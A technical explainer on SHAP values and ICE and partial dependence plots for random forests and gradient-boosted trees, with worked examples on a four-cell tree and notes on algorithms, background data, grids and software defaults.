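# SHAP and ICE plots for tree-ensemble regression: what each shows and what each hides

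## Tree ensembles and the two kinds of explanation

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common kinds. Analysts use them on tabular data, where each row is an observation and each column a feature, and often for regression, where the outcome is a number, such as a house price, the concentration of a metal in a rock, or the number of bikes a city rents out in an hour. They are often very accurate on such data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compares gradient-boosted trees with linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets, and the boosted trees were the most accurate on all three.

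But nobody can read such a model directly. A person can follow one small tree, but the mortality model in the same study had 6,765 trees, and listing the paths that one patient takes through them would explain very little. Analysts therefore tend to study how the model's predictions depend on the features rather than examine its trees. They can use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values, which divide one prediction among the features, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one prediction would change if one feature changed.

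### How trees, forests and boosted trees predict

A regression tree cuts the space of feature values into regions and predicts a single number in each. The algorithm that grows it starts with all the training rows and searches for the feature and threshold whose split reduces the squared error most, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. A group that it splits no further is a leaf, and the tree's prediction there is the average outcome of the leaf's training rows. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes a tree with J leaves as

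h(x) = b₁·1(x ∈ R₁) + b₂·1(x ∈ R₂) + … + b_J·1(x ∈ R_J)

Here R₁ to R_J are the regions, b₁ to b_J are the leaf averages, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The regions cover the whole feature space without overlapping, so exactly one term applies to each row.

Two features are enough for a useful example. The four-cell tree predicts 10 if x1 and x2 are both above 0, and otherwise 0. Suppose that its 100 training rows fall into the cells as follows:

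| x1 | x2 | Training rows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above 0 | 40 | 10 |
| above 0 | at or below 0 | 10 | 0 |
| at or below 0 | above 0 | 10 | 0 |
| at or below 0 | at or below 0 | 40 | 0 |

The mean prediction is 40 × 10 / 100 = 4. The two features are associated, since both are above 0 or neither is in 80 of the 100 rows. Two splits produce the whole function, and the predictions are the same whether the tree splits on x1 or x2 first. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a tree of the same form in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, with fever and cough as its features, but they spread the training rows evenly over the four combinations of the two.

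For regression, a random forest's output is the average of its trees' predictions, as LIMSWiki's *Random forest* defines it. In Breiman's (2001) *Random Forests*, each tree gets its own random sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, so about a third of the rows stay out of any one tree. At each split the algorithm considers only a small random group of features, and it grows the tree to full size without pruning. A tree this deep fits the noise in its own sample, but averaging cancels much of that noise as long as the trees do not all make the same errors. Breiman randomises the features as well as the rows to make the trees' errors differ.

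Gradient boosting adds up small trees, one after another. For squared error, Friedman's algorithm begins with the average outcome as the prediction for every row. It then computes the residuals (outcome minus current prediction), fits a small tree to them, adds a fraction of that tree to the model and goes round again:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν·h_m(x)

where h_m is the m-th tree and ν, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Small steps need more trees but usually give a better model. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 training rows, full steps (ν = 1) gave their best fit after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. With ν = 0.06 the error came down to 0.32, after 326 trees. Friedman could not fully explain the gain and called it a mystery.

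Both kinds of ensemble are step functions. Each tree is constant inside a leaf and jumps at a threshold, so a sum or average of trees is also flat between thresholds, but with many more and usually much smaller steps. This reduces accuracy less than one might expect. On 100 smooth target functions, Friedman found that boosted trees had about the same average absolute error as MARS, a regression method that fits continuous curves. But the steps do affect explanation. The slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an analyst has to compare predictions at separate feature values instead of taking derivatives.

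### Main effects, interactions and additivity

Any model f with p features can be written as a constant, plus functions of one feature, plus functions of two features, and so on:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ g_j(x_j) + Σ g_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA decomposition. The term g_j(x_j) is the main effect of feature j, the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. The term g_jk(x_j, x_k) is the interaction of features j and k, the part that depends on the two jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Later terms hold interactions of three or more features. A feature is additive if it takes part in no interaction, in which case, as Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, put it, the model splits into two separate functions:

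f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_−j(x_−j)

with x_−j standing for all the features except j. A model is additive if this holds for every feature.

A simple check for additivity also works for step functions. If feature j is additive, moving it from one fixed value to another changes the prediction by the same amount in every row. The four-cell tree fails this check because raising x1 from below 0 to above 0 adds 10 to the prediction when x2 is above 0 and nothing otherwise.

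The size of the interaction depends on a convention, because one can shift amounts between the terms without changing their sum. Friedman chooses the main effects that together come closest to the model. For the four-cell tree and its 100 rows, the closest additive function in squared error starts at −1 and adds 5 for each feature that is above 0. It gives 9 where both features are above 0 and the tree predicts 10, 4 where only one is above 0, and −1 where neither is. Each main effect is a step of 5, and the interaction is the remainder, which is +1 in the cells with both or neither above 0 and −4 in the other two. Other conventions, such as those that treat the features as independent, can give other remainders, but none can make the interaction zero everywhere.

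An analyst can limit in advance how many features interact in a boosted-tree model by limiting the number of leaves per tree. A tree with J leaves has at most J − 1 splits, so it can involve at most J − 1 features jointly, and adding trees does not raise that limit. Two-leaf trees therefore always give an additive model. Friedman compared tree sizes on two real datasets. Interactions hardly mattered for predicting income in a survey of 9,409 shopping-mall customers, where the relative error was 0.60 with two leaves per tree and 0.59 with 21. The error for the titanium content of 13,317 garnets dropped from 0.58 with two leaves to 0.48 with three.

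### ICE curves and partial dependence plots

An ICE curve belongs to one row and one feature. To draw it, the analyst takes the row, replaces the feature's value with each of a series of values in turn, leaves the row's other features as they are, and plots the model's predictions. For row i and feature j the curve is

ICE_i(v) = f(v, x_−j of row i)

with v running over the range of the feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these plots in a paper that first circulated in 2013 and reached a journal in 2015. If the feature is additive, all its curves have one shape and differ only in height.

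The four-cell tree has two distinct ICE curves for x1. For the 50 rows with x2 above 0, the curve jumps from 0 to 10 as x1 passes 0. For the other 50 rows, it is flat at 0. Ten of the rows whose curve jumps have x1 at or below 0, so the model predicts 0 for them but would predict 10 if x1 alone rose above 0.

The partial dependence plot (PDP) is the average of all the ICE curves for a feature:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ ICE_i(v)

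The partial dependence plot, from Friedman's 2001 paper on boosting, is older than the ICE plot. It shows the average of the ICE curves. For x1 in the four-cell tree, half the ICE curves jump from 0 to 10 and half stay at 0, so the partial dependence curve rises from 0 to 5, although no row's own curve does.

Averaging can hide a feature's effect almost entirely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome fell with the feature X₂ at a slope of −5 when a third feature was negative, and rose at a slope of +5 otherwise. They fitted boosted trees, and the PDP of X₂ came out almost flat, while the ICE curves showed one group of rising lines and one of falling lines. In 2001, Friedman had already recommended the PDP for cases where a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the others. He also suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen rows to see how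 far they stray from the average, which is essentially an ICE plot.

The same paper also describes a shortcut for trees that can give a different answer from plain averaging. The program walks down the tree instead of predicting for every row. At a split on the plotted feature it follows the matching branch, and at any other split it follows both, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. Suppose the four-cell tree splits on x1 first. Of the 50 training rows with x1 above 0, 40 have x2 above 0, so the shortcut gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 for x1 above 0, where plain averaging gives 5. If the tree splits on x2 first, the shortcut also gives 5. The two trees make identical predictions, and the shortcut's results differ only because x1 and x2 are correlated.

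### SHAP values and SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP value also belongs to one row and one feature, but it is a single number. It is the share of the row's prediction, measured from the average prediction, that the Shapley formula credits to that feature. The shares add up exactly:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p

where φ₀ is the average prediction and φ_j is the SHAP value of feature j. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players, and it averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. In the four-cell tree, a row with both features above 0 has a prediction 6 above the mean, so its two SHAP values sum to 6. In every other row they sum to −4.

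Lundberg and Lee published the first fast SHAP algorithm for tree ensembles in June 2017 and built it into XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people without any particular training the fever-and-cough tree, in which the average risk is 20 and a person with both symptoms has a risk of 80, and asked them to divide the extra 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This is modest support for SHAP, since the test used one tree in which the two features play the same part. The 2019 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2020, extended the test to twelve cases on four small trees, and SHAP matched the consensus answer in all of them.

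A SHAP dependence plot draws each row of data as a point, with one feature's value on the horizontal axis and that feature's SHAP value on the vertical axis. Lundberg and colleagues introduced and named it in 2018 as an alternative to the PDP. A PDP is a single line, but the points of a dependence plot can spread vertically because of interactions between features. In the mortality model from Lundberg and colleagues' 2019 paper, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted log-hazard of death by anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Age explained most of the difference, because the model added more risk for high blood pressure in younger people.

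### The question that each tool answers

A SHAP value measures how far a feature's actual value moved the prediction for a row from the average prediction. It depends on which rows the analyst uses to compute that average, so it can change even when the model and the row stay the same. An ICE curve shows what the model would predict for the row if the feature had other values, and it depends only on the model and the row. Both describe the model, and they describe the real world only as far as the model has captured it.

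SHAP and ICE can explain the same prediction very differently, as they do for the 40 rows of the four-cell tree where neither feature is above 0. Both ICE curves for these rows are flat at 0, because raising x1 alone or x2 alone doesn't change the prediction. But the prediction is 4 below the mean, and the SHAP values must sum to −4, so at least one feature gets a negative SHAP value even though changing that feature alone would not change the prediction.

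## Computing SHAP values for a tree ensemble

The Shapley formula works with average predictions. Take one row, treat the features in a set S as known and the rest as unknown, and write v(S) for the model's average output given the known values. With nothing known, v(∅) is the average prediction φ₀. With every feature known, v(S) is the row's own prediction f(x). The SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

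w(S) = |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature j. Here p is the number of features and |S| the number of features in S. The difference in square brackets is the change in average output when feature j becomes known in addition to those in S. The weight comes from averaging over all orders: p features can become known in p! orders, and in |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! of these the features in S come first, then j, then the others. With three features the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two. With two features every weight is 1/2:

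φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

### Properties of the values

In any one order, the average output starts at v(∅) and ends at f(x), so the changes add up to f(x) − v(∅). The SHAP values are the averages of these changes over all orders, so they add up to the same total. Lundberg and colleagues call this property local accuracy. A feature that never changes v gets a SHAP value of zero. This includes any feature that no tree splits on, provided v comes from one of the two tree methods described below. The SHAP values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so a program can explain an ensemble one tree at a time.

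Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's SHAP value does not fall. Lundberg and colleagues show that an earlier method, by Saabas, lacks this property. That method follows the row's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in average output. The fever-and-cough tree splits on fever first. For a person with both symptoms, the average risk goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. A second tree adds 10 points of risk for a cough and splits on cough first. The average now goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25. Cough contributes more to the second tree's output, but its credit under Saabas's method falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

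Lundberg and colleagues also cite a proof that no other additive division has local accuracy, consistency and a third, rather trivial property called missingness (a feature that is already missing gets no credit). But the proof takes v as given, so it does not settle how to average over the unknown features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. Software for tree ensembles offers two ways to do the averaging.

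### Path-dependent or interventional

Interventional SHAP keeps the row's known feature values, copies the unknown ones from a background row, computes the prediction, and averages the predictions over all background rows. Path-dependent SHAP uses no background data and walks down each tree the same way as Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence. It follows one branch at a split on a known feature and takes a weighted average of both branches at a split on an unknown one, and it has the same weakness as Friedman's shortcut.

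The four-cell tree shows the difference for a row with both features above 0, where the prediction is 10 and the mean is 4. The interventional values use the 100 training rows as background data.

| | Interventional | Path-dependent, x1 at the root | Path-dependent, x2 at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| v with x1 known | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| v with x2 known | 5 | 5 | 8 |
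| v with both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of x1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of x2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In the interventional column, when only one feature is known, the model predicts 10 for half the background rows and 0 for the other half, so v is 5 and each SHAP value is ½ · (5 − 4) + ½ · (10 − 5) = 3.

Now let the tree split on x1 first. With only x1 known, v is 8, as in the shortcut. With only x2 known, the walk takes both branches at the root with weight one half, and v is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The SHAP value of x1 is ½ · (8 − 4) + ½ · (10 − 5) = 4.5, and x2 gets ½ · (5 − 4) + ½ · (10 − 8) = 1.5. With x2 at the root the two values change places, although every prediction stays the same. (For the rows with neither feature above 0, whose ICE curves are flat, all three columns would give −2 and −2.)

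Lundberg and colleagues intended the walk to estimate the conditional expectation, which is the mean prediction among rows that share the known values. In the data that mean is 8 whether x1 or x2 is the known feature, because 80% of the rows with either feature above 0 also have the other above 0. The walk gives 8 when the known feature is at the root and 5 when it is the one below. It accounts for the correlation only where the known feature is higher in the tree than the unknown one, so path-dependent values combine conditional and interventional values in proportions that depend on the tree's layout. In an ensemble, the effects of different layouts can offset each other. If half the trees split on x1 first and half on x2, the averaged values are again 3 and 3, but nothing guarantees that balance.

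Path-dependent SHAP is convenient because the model file already holds the counts of training rows, so the analyst doesn't have to choose background data. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used version because it takes little compute, but acknowledges that it can explain equivalent trees differently. Path-dependent SHAP also weights the branches by real training rows. Interventional SHAP instead evaluates the model on rows that combine values from two sources, and when features are strongly correlated, some of these combinations may hardly ever occur in the data.

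Interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's predictions and the background data, so restructuring a tree without changing its predictions does not affect them. The analyst can also choose the comparison by choosing the background data. If the background data are the training rows, v with only x1 known is the height of the partial dependence curve at the row's value of x1 (here 5), which makes interventional values directly comparable with ICE curves. Interventional SHAP is therefore the better starting point for an analyst who plans to use both.

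### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

With p features there are 2^p subsets, more than a billion for 30 features. Evaluating every tree for every subset takes time proportional to T · L · 2^p, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm computes the same path-dependent values in time proportional to T · L · D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree.

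This is possible because each leaf's part in v(S) is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to the leaf:

leaf's part in v(S) = b · Π (o_k if feature k is in S, z_k if it is not)

Here b is the leaf's prediction. The factor z_k is the share of training rows that went the leaf's way at the path's splits on feature k, multiplied together if there are several. The factor o_k is 1 if the row itself meets the conditions of all those splits and 0 if it fails any. Features that are not on the path have no influence on the leaf. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

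1. On the way down from the root, it records z_k and o_k for each feature it meets.
2. It keeps running totals of the products, one total for subsets with no known feature, one for subsets with a single known feature, and so on. The Shapley weight depends on the size of the subset, so a single total would not do.
3. If the path splits on the same feature again, it takes the feature's old factors out of the totals and puts the combined ones in.
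4. At the leaf, it takes out each feature j in turn. The totals then give the weighted average product of the other features' factors, and j gets a credit of b · (o_j − z_j) times that average.
5. It adds up the credits over all leaves and all trees.

In the four-cell tree with x1 at the root, only one leaf contributes, the one that predicts 10. It has z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = 0.8, and both o's equal to 1. The average factor for x2 is (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9, so the credit for x1 is 10 · (1 − 0.5) · 0.9 = 4.5, as in the table. Removing one feature from the totals takes about D operations, and a path has at most D features, which gives the D².

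Lundberg and colleagues could compute SHAP values for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The alternative, estimating the values by sampling subsets of features, works for any model but leaves random error in the results. In their later paper on three medical datasets, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that low-variance sampling would take almost two days of processor time for the kidney-disease data alone.

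Interventional SHAP uses a different traversal of each tree, repeated for every background row. Where the explained row and the background row take the same branch, the program follows it. Where they take different branches, it follows both and records which row each branch belongs to. Suppose it reaches a leaf with prediction b after following only the explained row on m features and only the background row on r features. Only subsets that include all of the m features and none of the r lead to this leaf. Summing the Shapley weights of these subsets gives a contribution of b · (m − 1)! · r! / (m + r)! for each of the m features and −b · m! · (r − 1)! / (m + r)! for each of the r features. The final values are averages over the background rows, so the running time is proportional to their number. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first complete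 proof that this algorithm is correct, years after it had come into routine use.

### The quadrature algorithms of 2026

Several groups had already made path-dependent TreeSHAP faster. Wettenstein and colleagues review these attempts and find a drawback in most of them. Two reduce D² to D but need preparation that grows exponentially with depth, and another suffers from rounding errors. The 2026 algorithms replace the running totals with an integral.

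The idea is to let each of the other features be known with probability t. For a fixed t, the average of the product of their factors is just the product of their averages, and the average of this over all t between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights exactly. The credit that feature j gets from a leaf becomes

b · (o_j − z_j) · ∫₀¹ Π_{k≠j} [(1 − t) · z_k + t · o_k] dt

For x1 in the four-cell tree, the integral of 0.8 + 0.2t is again 0.9. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes such integrals as a weighted sum of the function's values at a few chosen points. With n points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. A path with d different features gives a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. The four-cell tree needs only one point, t = 0.5.

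Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points for every path. This gives exact values for paths with up to 16 different features, and in their tests the error on longer paths was too small to show in single-precision numbers. The work at each node no longer depends on the tree's depth. They compared their program with XGBoost's older TreeSHAP on 12 models, explaining 1,000 rows with each. On a CPU, their program was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the previous GPU program. The gain is largest for big models. For a California house-price model with 1,000 trees and about 3,700 leaves per tree, the CPU time fell from 29.0 to 7.7 seconds. For a small model of the same prices, both programs took about 0.003 seconds. Accuracy may matter more than speed for very deep trees, since on one image dataset the older algorithm's values stopped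 adding up properly beyond a depth of 32.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same integral for a wider class of models and also for interventional values. The user sets a tolerance, and the program calculates beforehand how many integration points will keep the error of every SHAP value below it. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, exact values took about five minutes per explanation, compared with 0.36 seconds at a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance covers only integration error, not rounding error or the error from using a limited number of background rows.

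For the same tree and the same version, these algorithms are all meant to compute the same number as TreeSHAP, so a SHAP value means the same thing whichever one is used.

### Choosing background data

An interventional SHAP value answers a question of the form "compared with what?", and the background data are the answer. In the four-cell tree, the row with both features above 0 gets these values when the comparison is with a single kind of background row:

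| Background row | Rows in the data | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both above 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| only x1 above 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| only x2 above 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| neither above 0 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Each column's average, weighted by the number of rows, is 3, the interventional value found earlier. If the reference data were only the 40 rows with neither feature above 0, the average prediction would be 0 and each feature would get 5 for the same prediction. Both results are correct. An analyst can use a random sample of all the houses to explain why a house is more expensive than average, or only the houses in its district to explain why it is more expensive than others there. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the reference data along with the values, since a reader cannot interpret the values without it.

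The documentation of SHAP, the Python package that most analysts use for these values, recommends a background sample of 100 to 1,000 random rows. RAPIDS, whose cuML library runs on GPUs, suggests starting with the same range. In the four-cell tree, if the background rows are a random sample from a large dataset with the same proportions, the SHAP value of 3 has a standard error of about 0.33 with 100 rows and about 0.1 with 1,000. The error with 100 rows is about a tenth of the value, which is tolerable for ranking a model's main features but not for comparing small effects. A second run with a different sample shows how far the values move.

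The SHAP component that fills in unknown features, `shap.maskers.Independent`, has a default limit of 100 rows. When it receives more, SHAP draws a sample from them, so an analyst who passes 1,000 rows may be using only 100. Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, the package logs a message when this happens, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). To use more rows, the analyst can build the component with a higher `max_samples` and pass it in place of the data.

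### Output scale and the additivity check

SHAP values are in the units of the output that the program explains. By default, this is the raw output, which is the sum or average of the trees. For a random forest, or for boosted trees fitted to squared error, the raw output is the prediction, in units such as euros, degrees or bikes. Boosted models of counts and of strictly positive amounts usually have a log link, which means that the trees predict the logarithm of the expected outcome and the program exponentiates their sum to get the prediction. According to the documentation for H2O, a machine-learning platform, the contributions and the constant term add up to the raw prediction before the inverse link is applied, and this equals the final prediction only for a Gaussian model.

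SHAP values on the log scale become multipliers when exponentiated. If the average raw output is 4.0 and a row has two SHAP values, +0.7 and −0.2, the raw output is 4.5 and the prediction is e^4.5, or about 90. The first feature multiplies the prediction by e^0.7, about 2.0, and the second by e^−0.2, about 0.82. The starting point, e^4.0 or about 55, is the geometric mean of the background predictions, which is lower than their ordinary average unless they are all equal. The same applies if the analyst took the logarithm of the outcome before training, but the software can't detect that transformation. ICE curves for such a model must also be on the log scale to be comparable with the SHAP values.

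In any version, an analyst should check that a row's SHAP values plus the average output equal the model's output for that row. The package checks this by default for raw outputs and raises an error if the sums don't match, but it is worth repeating the check by hand to see which scale the values are on. A mismatch usually means that the analyst compared raw outputs with transformed predictions, or compared rows in a different order. According to XGBoost's *Prediction* page, after early stopping the scikit-learn interface predicts with the best number of trees, while the native interface uses all of them. Contributions from the native interface will then not add up to predictions from the scikit-learn interface.

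Values can pass this check without being the ones the analyst wanted. In the four-cell tree, for example, 3 + 3 and 4.5 + 1.5 both equal 6. Saabas values also pass, and the package still offers them through `approximate=True`, with a warning that they put too much weight on the lower splits.

### Software defaults in 2026

The defaults below come from SHAP's documentation as of June 2026, XGBoost's as of July 2026, and Microsoft's *LightGBM* manual, dated 20 June 2026.

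| Program | Call | Version of SHAP | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | `TreeExplainer(model, data)` | interventional if the call includes background data, otherwise path-dependent | raw output |
| XGBoost | `predict(..., pred_contribs=True)` | path-dependent | raw output |
| LightGBM | `predict(..., pred_contrib=True)` | path-dependent | raw output |

The package's rule, `feature_perturbation="auto"`, dates from version 0.47.0 (March 2025). A release candidate for version 0.53.0 (September 2026) lists no change to it. Under this rule, adding or dropping one argument changes the kind of SHAP value computed, and the shape of the output doesn't reveal the change. An analyst can avoid this problem by setting `feature_perturbation` explicitly. The cuML library follows the same rule. The Python package shapiq uses path-dependent values unless the analyst asks for interventional ones and supplies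 a reference dataset.

XGBoost and LightGBM compute SHAP values only on request. Both return one column per feature, plus a last column that holds the constant φ₀. According to its June 2026 release notes, XGBoost 3.3.0 replaced its TreeSHAP code with the quadrature algorithm. The change also affects users of the SHAP package, which calls XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

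Neither boosting program takes background data in these calls. To get interventional values for a model from either one, an analyst passes the trained model and a background sample to `TreeExplainer`, which also accepts most of scikit-learn's tree models, including its random forests. The analyst supplies the rows to explain separately, and they need not come from the training data.

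## Drawing ICE curves for a tree ensemble

SHAP values for trees need a special algorithm, but for ICE curves the analyst needs only the model's ordinary prediction function. For a feature j, the steps are:

1. Choose the rows to draw curves for.
2. Choose a grid of m values for the feature.
3. For each grid value, copy all the chosen rows and overwrite feature j with that value, leaving the other features alone.
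4. Predict the outcome for every copied row.
5. For each original row, plot its m predictions against the grid values and join the points with a line.

Averaging the predictions at each grid value gives the PDP. The rows can come from the training data or new data. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest drawing one curve per feature for a single new row, to see which changes would move that row's prediction most.

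### Cost compared with TreeSHAP

With n rows and m grid values, the model makes n · m predictions per feature. For 1,000 rows, 100 grid values and 10 features, that is a million predictions.

For each prediction, the program follows one path down every tree, so one ICE curve with m grid values takes time proportional to m · T · D, for T trees of depth D. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T · L · D² per row, where L is the number of leaves per tree, but this covers all the features. TreeSHAP therefore takes about as long as ICE curves for L · D / m features. With a grid of 100 values, that is about four features for boosted trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, and 1,250 features for a forest whose trees have 5,000 leaves and a depth of 25. ICE curves are therefore much faster than TreeSHAP for a forest of fully grown trees. These estimates are based on step counts and ignore how long each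 step takes, and the quadrature algorithms of 2026 make the comparison more favourable to SHAP. The running time of interventional SHAP also grows with the number of background rows, which does not affect the running time of an ICE curve.

### Choosing the rows

Thousands of curves on one plot merge into a solid band, and nobody can follow a single line. *Individual Conditional Expectations (ICE)*, a documentation page for the Python explanation package scikit-explain, puts the limit of readability at about 200 curves. Thin, partly transparent lines help a little.

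Analysts usually draw ICE curves for a random sample of rows, which can miss small groups. If the predictions for 1% of 10,000 rows respond to the feature in an unusual way, a sample of 200 contains two of those rows on average, and about 13% of samples that size contain none. An analyst who suspects that a group is different should sample from it separately. Drawing a second random sample is a quick way to check whether the first was typical.

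Scikit-learn's `subsample` option draws at most 1,000 ICE curves by default, but it doesn't reduce the computing time. According to the plotting code in *partial_dependence.py*, scikit-learn computes the curves for every row it receives before it selects which ones to draw. With 100,000 rows and 100 grid values, it makes ten million predictions per feature and discards 99% of the curves. Passing in a smaller sample of rows is faster, but the PDP is then computed from that sample too.

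### Choosing the grid

Since a tree ensemble is a step function, the ideal grid has one point on each flat stretch. Goldstein and colleagues come close to this by using every observed value of the feature. Trees place their thresholds between observed values, so if the grid holds all the training values, the curve is correct at each of them and can miss only details between neighbouring values. But the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of rows, reaching 100 million for 10,000 rows with distinct values. For a small model, the analyst can get the exact curve by reading the feature's thresholds from the trees and putting one grid value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

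Most programs use a shorter grid. The textbook chapter *Interpretable Machine Learning* uses 20 evenly spaced values for the living area of houses in Ames, Iowa, from 334 to 5,095 square feet, so the points are about 251 square feet apart. If the prediction jumps at 1,600 square feet, the plot shows a gentle slope from 1,587 to 1,837. If it jumps up at 1,600 and back down at 1,800, the plot misses both jumps. Half of the grid also lies above 2,700 square feet, a size that few of the houses reach.

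A quantile grid, with the same number of rows between each pair of neighbouring values, avoids wasting points in this way. It also suits trees, which can have many thresholds only where there are many distinct observed values. In the tails, however, its points are far apart, and a long straight line may join two of them. An even grid is better for seeing the shape over the whole range, as long as it is fine enough. To check this, the analyst can double the number of grid values. If slopes turn into steps or new bumps appear, the first grid was too coarse.

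The scikit-learn source file *_partial_dependence.py* (Prettenhofer, Stephens and Hug) builds the grid using one of two rules. If the feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, the grid consists of those values, so hour of the day gets all 24. Otherwise, the grid has 100 evenly spaced values from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Cutting off the tails keeps a few extreme values from stretching the plot, but it leaves about a tenth of the rows with their own value outside the plotted range. The second rule fails when a feature nearly always has the same value. For example, if rainfall is zero in 96% of the hours and takes a hundred or more different values in the rest, both percentiles are zero and the program stops with an error, so the analyst has to supply the grid.

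### Categorical features

The grid for a categorical feature is its list of categories. These usually have no natural order, so a line connecting them has no meaning, and its slope depends on how the analyst sorted them. Separate dots are better, or a box plot of how much each row's prediction changes when its category is switched from a reference category to another.

A line does no harm when a feature has only two categories, since there is only one change to show. Goldstein and colleagues drew such a plot for a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model, a Bayesian sum of trees, predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The PDP was flat, but switching individual patients from therapy to the drug changed their predicted scores by −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of observed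 scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

As of version 1.7.2, scikit-learn does not draw ICE curves for a feature declared categorical. If the analyst omits the declaration and the categories are stored as numbers, scikit-learn treats the codes as quantities and connects the predictions at each code with a line. With 100 or more categories, the evenly spaced grid may include values such as 12.4 that match no category.

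One-hot encoding gives each category its own 0/1 column, so changing one column at a time produces houses that are in two districts at once or in none. The analyst has to change all the district columns together. The easiest way is to make the encoder part of the model, so that the ICE program changes the original district column and the encoder sets the 0/1 columns.

### Centring the curves

Uncentred curves start at different heights because the rows differ in their other features, and the gaps between curves are often much larger than the effect of the plotted feature. In the Ames example, the model's predictions run from about $47,000 to $663,000. Between 334 and 1,586 square feet, the PDP rises by about $21,600, or 3.5% of that range. On an axis tall enough for all the curves, a curve that rises by $10,000 over this stretch looks much the same as one that rises by $30,000. In the chapter's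 own plot, the curves seem nearly parallel until they are centred.

Goldstein and colleagues centre each curve by subtracting its value at a chosen point v*:

centred ICE_i(v) = ICE_i(v) − ICE_i(v*)

All the curves then pass through zero at v*, and the height elsewhere is the change in the prediction from that starting point. They recommend the smallest or largest observed value for v*. The alternative is to subtract each curve's own mean:

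centred ICE_i(v) = ICE_i(v) − mean of ICE_i over the feature's values

Either way, an additive feature gives a single line, because the subtraction removes everything that depends on the row's other features.

When there is an interaction, the two kinds of centring give different pictures. Take the function behind the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues in which the slope changes sign, leaving out the noise:

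f(x) = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·1(x3 ≥ 0)

Each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curves for x2 are straight lines, with a slope of −5 if x3 is below 0 and +5 otherwise.

| Centring | Rows | x2 = −1 | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at x2 = −1 | x3 below 0 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| at x2 = −1 | x3 at or above 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| at the mean | x3 below 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| at the mean | x3 at or above 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

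The two slopes differ by 10 everywhere, but where the curves meet depends on the centring. The curves form a fan when centred at −1 and a cross when centred at the mean. From the fan, a reader might think that x3 matters only when x2 is high, while the cross makes x3 seem not to matter in the middle. The analyst should therefore compare the shapes of centred curves, not the gaps between them at a single value.

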